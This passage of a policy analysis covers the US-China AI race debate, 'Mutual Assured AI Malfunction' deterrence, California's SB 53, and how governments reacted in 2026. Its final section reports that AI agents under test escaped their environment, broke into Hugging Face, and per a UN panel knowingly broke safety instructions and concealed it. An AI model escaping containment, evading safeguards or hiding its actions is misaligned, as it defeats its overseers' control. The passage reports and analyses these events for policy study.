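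Shortly afterwards, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion, invested mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Critics see a conflict of interest because the fund profits if governments and companies act on his argument, though someone who believed the argument would also invest this way.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report to it annually, made the most explicit official call for a race. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The commission also wanted long-term contracts for leading AI companies. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

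Congress did not fund such a programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The shared comparison is weak evidence of influence, because Americans have described big technical projects this way for decades. The order also concerned scientific research rather than acquiring AGI.

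### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a paper that made a rather different argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that a bid for AI dominance would invite attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplied data for training models. No government commissioned the paper.

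"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that states have reason to sabotage a rival's race to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Data centres are also relatively easy to sabotage. A state could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. The expectation of such a response should deter governments from making the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the situation stable, it recommends clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is happening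 inside them.

The other two parts of the strategy are more conventional. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and powerful models away from terrorists, partly by tracking where the chips are. Competitiveness would include making more chips in the United States and adopting AI in the armed forces.

The paper is hard to reconcile with what two of its authors had supported weeks earlier. In January 2025 SCSP, which Schmidt chairs, had asked for Manhattan-style programmes to secure American domination. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Schmidt and Wang may have changed their minds, or they may distinguish between a strong lead and a bid for total dominance, though a rival would find it hard to tell the two apart.

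Whether the threat of sabotage is credible depends on what the rival believes. In a simple version, if sabotage would stop the project, a state gains from it only when:

p × L > q × W

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state should sabotage a rival's superintelligence project if p × L > q × W, where p is the chance that the project would otherwise end in disaster for the state, L is the size of that loss, q is the chance that sabotage leads to war, and W is the cost of the war. If a war would be half as bad as the disaster and sabotage has a 20% chance of causing one, the right-hand side is 0.1 × L, so the state should sabotage the project if it puts p at 50% but not if it puts p at 5%. Chinese leaders who regard superintelligence as remote would not sabotage an American project, so it would go ahead undeterred. MAIM therefore works only if rival governments already take warnings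 about superintelligence seriously.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, could escalate. If companies learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, and they consider that situation dangerously unstable. They also expect deterrence to be temporary. They accept that MAIM differs from racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides.

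AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts cannot count them as they count planes or missiles, so two states may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Under MAIM, a government could bomb a harmless data centre or overlook a dangerous research advance that needed no new facilities. Inspections might reduce these errors, but rivals that trusted each other enough to allow them might also be able to negotiate limits.

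### What the AI Action Plan kept

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 federal actions. Its first line describes the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. The think tank SCSP (2025) welcomed the plan the same day as broadly aligned with its own long-held vision. In a later newsletter, *Winning the AI Race*, SCSP wrote that the plan's posture "aligns closely" with recommendations it had sent to the White House.

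This alignment is only weak evidence of influence. The White House had asked for comments and received more than 10,000, many of them from companies and groups that also wanted to beat China. Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in OpenAI's submission alone. Specific proposals are a better test of influence than the general aim, and the plan treated them quite differently.

| Proposal | Where it had appeared | In the Action Plan |
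|---|---|---|
| Make winning the national aim | NSCAI, SCSP | Yes, as "global dominance" |
| Build AGI through a government programme | SCSP, the US-China commission | No |
| Spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research | NSCAI | No target |
| License the training of powerful models | Gladstone | No |
| Track the location of advanced chips | Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, as something to explore |
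| Test frontier models for national security risks | Gladstone and many others | Yes, working with developers |

In the row on chips, both texts propose using features of the chips themselves to verify where they are. The White House may have taken this idea from the paper, but it could also have taken it from other researchers, who had suggested it earlier, or from a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The deterrence argument, the paper's most distinctive contribution, does not appear in the plan.

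Most of the risk proposals that survived were ones that officials could present as protecting the country from enemies or accidents. The plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine Chinese models for security flaws. It also called for screening of synthetic DNA orders, preparation for AI incidents, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems. CAISI had been the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in June 2025, and much of the testing continued under the new name.

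Researchers adapted their language too. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, borrows its title from Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that too much regulation would paralyse AI. It presents managing risk as necessary for progress, and argues that an AI disaster could set the industry back for years, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. CNAS then calls for measures that a safety campaigner could support: more money and authority for CAISI, protection for whistleblowers, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.

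Framing AI risk in terms of competition has limits. Officials who want to win can readily accept a test of whether a model helps terrorists, because it takes little time and protects the country. They have much less reason to accept a rule that might delay an American model by six months. They are therefore more likely to support testing than any commitment to act on a bad result, and to take warnings about Chinese spies more seriously than warnings about loss of control.

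The aim of winning also left most practical choices open. Biden's officials thought the first country to build AGI might gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China the chips needed to build it. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese systems to use American chips than for China to develop its own. The competition studies had helped make winning a goal of both administrations, but the Trump administration used that goal to justify loosening chip controls that NSCAI's alumni had helped create.

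### The dispute over race language

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the main objection, arguing that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. It could discourage cooperation and careful thought about safety, they argued, and could help start a real race. Later critics went further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". On this view, the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

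The most detailed evidence comes from a Transformer article based on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that if the competition depended entirely on computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

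The critics also point to who benefits. *Transformer* recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values and that several senators then adopted the link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a bipartisan consensus that regulation must not weaken the country against China. *Transformer* also has a stake in this argument. Its main funder has supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations whose ideas the article examines, and the writer worked on the paper she draws on, though neither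 tie changes the content of the Chinese plans.

Defenders of the race studies reply that the competition exists regardless of what analysts write. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race to intensify as part of a wider US-China rivalry. In 2017, before NSCAI existed, China announced its goal of leading the world in AI, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Public plans may also omit the most important information. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concedes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from speeches and published rules.

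Much of this dispute comes from conflating different claims. There is overwhelming evidence that China and the United States compete over AI, commercially and militarily, but little evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI. The claim that the winner would gain permanent dominance is a forecast that nobody can yet check. Defenders are therefore mostly right about the competition, though critics are mostly right about the race to AGI. A study goes wrong when it uses good evidence of competition, such as patents or electricity supply, to support a policy that makes sense only if there is a race to AGI. SCSP's memo compared the two countries on those measures before calling for Manhattan-style programmes.

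Evidence that the language is self-fulfilling is weaker. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That fits the expected mechanism, but it is only one remark. To show more, researchers would need Chinese documents that cite American studies or policies as a reason for speeding up. Such documents are most likely to concern the chip controls, which gave Beijing a concrete reason to build its own supply.

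By late 2026, Trump routinely described AI as a race. In September he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", even though he and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May. Specialists were more cautious. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) described the United States and China as following "dramatically different strategies", and Rendall and colleagues concluded in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In an August report, CNAS (2026) examined whether and how far China was pursuing AGI before advising Washington on how to compete and where to cooperate.

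## How reports become legislation

California's frontier AI law is the best-documented case of a report on AI risk leading to legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report, legislators cited it in the law, and the state publishes successive drafts of its bills, so anyone can check which recommendations made it into the final text.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of his next bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a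 state board to oversee the rules. A first offence could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model.

The bill was the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists that year, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He also wanted any rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

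Newsom asked three experts to lead that work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he also promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session. The group therefore started with several of the conditions that Weiss thought research needs to settle a decision. A governor with the power to decide had said what information he wanted and roughly when he would use it. But Fortune (2024) reported that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. By choosing her, Newsom made it likely that the group would recommend something milder than the bill.

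### From the expert report to SB 53

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final text on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose more about their models and that outsiders should be able to check what they disclose. To show how little companies disclosed, it cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, who averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use.

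Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It originally proposed protections for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. By 8 July, three weeks after the final report, he had added requirements for large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom signed an amended version on 29 September. The table compares the report's recommendations with the text of the law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

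| Subject | What the report recommended | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclosure of risks and of the measures against them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Tests before release | Disclosure of developers' own tests and of outside ones | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved |
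| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public may report too |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law | Protection for such reports, but only from employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside evaluation | Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | Nothing |
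| Thresholds | Ways to update which companies the rules cover | A state department recommends changes each year |

The law counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

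### What the legislature left out

The largest omission was independent checking, the "verify" half of the report's motto. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their own models. In July the Assembly committee added a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up. The final law doesn't require audits, only that large developers describe how they use outside evaluators.

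Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. The July draft covered any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The final law requires a developer to report a theft only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a leading model without the developer having to report it. The report had recommended starting with a narrow list of incidents so that trivial ones would not overwhelm officials. However, it also praised reporting systems in other industries for collecting near misses, and a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is a good example of one.

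The final law also protects fewer whistleblowers than the July draft, which covered all employees and some outside firms. Its special protections cover only employees responsible for safety risks. California's general whistleblower protection still covers other employees who report a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. The special protections also exclude contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Luskin (2025) still considered the law a step forward, partly because it gives employees a secure way to report concerns and requires companies to tell them their rights.

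The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

California returned to independent checking a year later. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as putting one of the expert group's main recommendations into law. The scheme is voluntary, so it creates a supply of approved assessors, but developers do not have to hire them. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California having a separate system, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

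### How much difference the report made

Almost everyone involved in SB 53 credited the report. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as building on the report's recommendations. It also quotes the group's three leaders, who say more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles. The legislature's analysts became more cautious as the bill changed. The Assembly committee wrote in July that the bill sought to implement the group's recommendations, but by September the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) described it as attempting to implement "some" of them.

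Newsom's praise is weak evidence of influence, because he had commissioned the report and would probably have credited it for almost any AI safety law he signed. The law's wording is better evidence. Five of its opening findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word, with a few notable changes. For example, the report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments, but the corresponding finding omits the evaluations. The drafters clearly worked from the report, but the findings impose no duties.

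Most of the duties are older. SB 1047 already included safety plans, whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. The revenue threshold had a different source. The Assembly committee first set it at $100 million, a figure Anthropic had mentioned nine days before the hearing when describing its ideas for transparency rules.

The report probably helped most by separating the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom could accept, mainly disclosure rules, from those he could not, such as the state board and the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also gave him a respectable reason to sign a bill from the same senator a year after the veto. He had other reasons to sign. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the report came out, and the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) used the report's release to attack the proposal. Leading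 developers were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily by then, which made a law requiring them less burdensome. Newsom might have signed something similar without the report, but the July amendments suggest it affected at least the timing and the wording.

### Briefings, testimony and fellowships

Few legislators have time to read long reports, so they rely on staff to summarize them. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 drew much of its description of the dangers from the International AI Safety Report. It also quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and cited *AI 2027* in a footnote about when AGI might arrive. Members who had read none of these could still learn their arguments from the analysis prepared for the hearing.

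Research groups write briefing books to make legislative staff's work easier. The Federation of American Scientists' eight-page *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* divides a risk into threat (who might cause harm), vulnerability (what could fail) and consequence (how bad the result would be). It also suggests questions for anyone who proposes a policy, such as what evidence would change their mind and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act. An aide could use these right away in a meeting with a lobbyist. The recommendations need more detail. For example, the booklet advises the government to track early warnings of new AI capabilities, but it does not name an agency to do this or say what should happen when a warning appears.

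Testimony puts an expert's claims on the public record and lets legislators question them. SB 53's findings cite both the expert report and testimony at legislative hearings as evidence that AI models could pose catastrophic risks. But hearings favor witnesses who can answer in two minutes, and committee leaders choose whom to invite.

Some groups also offer legislators a draft bill. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that it helped to write the text and campaigns for it. Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. In a letter that the Senate analysis reproduces, Secure AI Project and its allies matched four of the report's recommendations to clauses of the bill. A law can also become a model for other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought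 it closer to SB 53. Legislatures that copy an earlier law may also copy its omissions, although Illinois passed a bill in 2026 that includes the audits California had dropped.

Fellowships place experts inside the offices that write laws. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and newer programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place technology specialists. The office gets skilled help at little or no cost, and the fellow learns which proposals a committee could pass. When a member has an hour to decide on an amendment, a fellow in the office can explain what a relevant report found, whereas its authors may not know the amendment exists. Because this advice is confidential, it is hard for outsiders to trace.

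### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, relies on meetings with individual parliamentarians, in which its staff explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence and ask them to support a public statement. The statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The group says it briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025.

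By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. That is a small share of the roughly 1,500 members of the Commons and the Lords, and the list also includes members of the devolved legislatures. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

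The campaign has therefore raised awareness and perhaps put the issue on the agenda, but it has not produced a law. A backbencher risks very little by signing a statement, and the briefings probably worked best on people who were already inclined to worry. A minister who later wants to introduce a bill could still use the list to see who would probably vote for it. ControlAI's method also suggests that people other than a report's authors can take it to officials. Two years after the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement, campaigners were using it to argue for a specific policy.

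### The Senate forums and the federal bills of 2026

To help US senators learn about AI together, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 participants between September and December 2023. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, and a later one dealt with doomsday scenarios. The four senators, who made up the Senate AI Working Group, released a roadmap in May 2024 that adopted the National Security Commission's $32 billion goal and left existing committees to write most of the legislation.

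No comprehensive law followed. The forums brought the subject to senators' attention, but the roadmap gave them no bill to vote on, and the committees had other priorities. Republicans then won the Senate, so Schumer lost control of its timetable when the new Congress met in January 2025. California's expert group had an advantage over the forums because the governor was waiting for its answer and a state senator was ready to use it.

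The most ambitious federal proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, $100 million a year and set transparency rules similar to those in SB 53. It would also require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate and whether the company followed them. In return, it would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years.

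That exchange divided people who wanted AI safety rules. Supporters of the bill argued that the federal government urgently needed to start building expertise, and that waiting for a more favourable Congress would waste time. Opponents included Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Critics of the ban on state rules warned that it might also block child safety laws. The ban would also have stopped states from strengthening their rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

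Party politics was a larger obstacle than the proposal's content. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. In September both Newsom and OpenAI were still urging Congress to set national rules. President Trump had meanwhile created a voluntary system for testing frontier models by executive order, which did not need a vote. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons was meant to pass as part of the annual defence act, the route that had worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

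### The EU's code of practice

The European Union took a more direct route by asking experts who write scientific assessments to help draft the rules. Its AI Act sets general duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from about 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against the most serious risks while also chairing the International AI Safety Report. One of the group's vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of that report.

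The code calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess four dangers in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The International AI Safety Report covers all four, as might be expected, since some of the same people worked on both texts. This overlap helped the EU because people who knew the evidence could object to proposed clauses based on a misreading of it.

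Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign still have to show that they comply with the act.

Few people do this work. Bengio and GovAI's Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair of the code, also commented on the draft California report, and a third vice-chair, Anka Reuel, helped write it. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Bengio and Anderljung to a 60-member scientific panel that supports enforcement of the AI Act. These experts fit Haas's description of an epistemic community, and if they share a mistaken assumption, several governments may adopt it at once.

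### Lobbying, federal override and turnover

An expert group usually disbands when it finishes its report, but companies can lobby until the governor signs the bill and then over how the state enforces it. The opponents of SB 53 included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and several other trade associations. Between July and September, amendments removed the bill's audits, its protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update its definitions. The public documents do not show which group asked for which change, though all three reduced what companies might have to do.

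Companies and investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic has backed a rival network, Public First, which supports safety rules. Transformer reported that both planned to spend money supporting the same Oklahoma congressman in 2026. Even if such spending rarely decides an election, legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill have to consider it, and an expert report can't protect them from it.

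The federal government can also block a state law after it passes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The 2026 House draft then proposed the three-year ban. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic AI risk.

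Turnover weakens a report's influence more slowly. Congressional aides often leave within a few years and fellowships commonly last only one or two, so an office can lose the one person who understood a report. California faces the same problem with its elected leaders. SB 53 requires the first recommendations on updating its definitions by 1 January 2027, and Governor Newsom's term ends a few days later. Wiener, who wrote both bills, spent 2026 running for Congress. The next governor will receive the recommendations without having negotiated the law or requested the report it was based on.

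### Whether funded experts have too much access

The fellowships have drawn the sharpest criticism. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies that worked on AI policy. The foundation also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics argued that one donor was steering Congress to focus on speculative disasters instead of present harms, and to favour rules such as licensing that large companies could afford more easily than their competitors.

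Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies or choose fellows for their views on AI risk. Defenders of such programmes add that legislatures lack technical staff, that fellows work for the member who accepts them, and that without fellows offices would depend even more on company lobbyists. These points are reasonable, but a programme can influence policy without giving any instructions if it recruits from a community that already shares a view. Industry's greater spending does not remove that problem, especially when a donor has interests in some of the same companies.

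Openness would help more than a ban. Weiss observed that legislators can allow for the known aims of an interest group. They can do the same for a fellow's funder only if the office discloses who pays the fellow's salary. The California group named its reviewers, published a draft and summarised the criticisms it received, so opponents could answer its arguments before Wiener put them into his bill. The Senate forums met in private, so outsiders had much less chance to answer the arguments made there.

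## How analyses of incidents prompt governments to act

When an AI system does something alarming, the incident can bring AI risk to heads of government much faster than the year California needed to get from a veto to a law. But they still need someone to explain the incident, because officials have to decide whether it was a one-off failure or a sign of a wider problem, and what they could do about it.

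Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid blacks out a city. If everyone accepts that an ordinary software bug caused it, the grid company fixes the bug and people move on. But if engineers had already described this kind of failure and can show that other grids are exposed to it, a minister has a national problem to solve and perhaps a draft rule to adopt. Without the blackout, few ministers would have read the engineers' work. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that how an incident is framed determines whether people see an isolated failure or a threat that justifies an exceptional response.

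### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report before the breach became public. On 21 September it released the first of its shorter briefs, which covered the breach. According to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), the panel released an unedited version so that leaders gathering in New York for the General Assembly would have it.

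The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluator METR and wider research. The panel gave two explanations of the breach. The more obvious was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The one that worried the panel more was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment.

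An agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it, so stronger safeguards of the same kind, including better cybersecurity, might also fail. For this reason the panel described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". It also pointed out that a failure in one company can spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

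The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control and gave no estimate of its likelihood or timing. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief explained what the incident meant but, in keeping with the panel's mandate, made no recommendations, leaving governments to decide how to respond. It did review how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

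Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the panel's explanation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system had done what its developers built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They thought the panel had treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery, and that legal liability was already a sufficient reason to act. They also objected to the language of the panel's brief, which states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand but describes some agents as having "willingly" taken a risk for the benefit of the group.

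This disagreement affects how governments should respond. If negligence was the main cause, American courts and regulators could deal with it under existing law. If the training methods are at fault, every developer that uses them has the same problem, and the case for international rules is stronger. Both explanations could be true, since a company can be careless in containing a system that its training has also made dangerous. Tucker and colleagues are right that holding a company liable does not require a theory of loss of control. The panel replied, in effect, that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover.

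### The week of 21 September

On the day the brief came out, Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published a two-page statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
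2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

When the Call was published on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Other counts differ because the Call stayed open for more signatures, and perhaps because two of the original signatories were from Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France,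 Japan and India had not signed by then.

The Call's demands are less strict than they first appear. It demands mandatory testing from companies, which cannot impose it on their competitors, and does not ask governments to pass a law. Its most ambitious demand, for an international institution, commits the signatories only to exploring the idea. These weak terms probably made it easier for so many governments to sign within days.

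António Guterres used his farewell address as UN Secretary-General to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI and to warn about killer robots. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland also pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the Future of Life Institute statement *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

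On Wednesday, the Security Council heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council it could not ignore the executives "because they are right". He promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

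The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were not persuaded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit at the time.

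American officials had often argued that safety rules would hold back the country's AI companies. But when the heads of two of those companies asked the Security Council for common standards, the administration still refused. A better scientific brief seems unlikely to have changed its position that week.

### Whether the brief prompted the Call

The panel's brief probably did not lead to the Call, although it came out first. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is 'unravelling'* (2026) was online by 12:33 UTC on 21 September, and the Finnish president's office posted the Call at 15:54. Twenty governments could hardly have read the brief and agreed on a joint text in a little over three hours.

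Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a Norwegian news report of 16 September, describes Støre as already in close contact with leaders abroad because of warnings from inside the AI industry. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

The week before, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had backed his central warning and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

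*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the best account of how the Call spread. It describes Støre texting other heads of government to ask for their support. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." At around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on a French island off Newfoundland. Leaders who already knew and trusted each other could agree before their officials had a published assessment to read.

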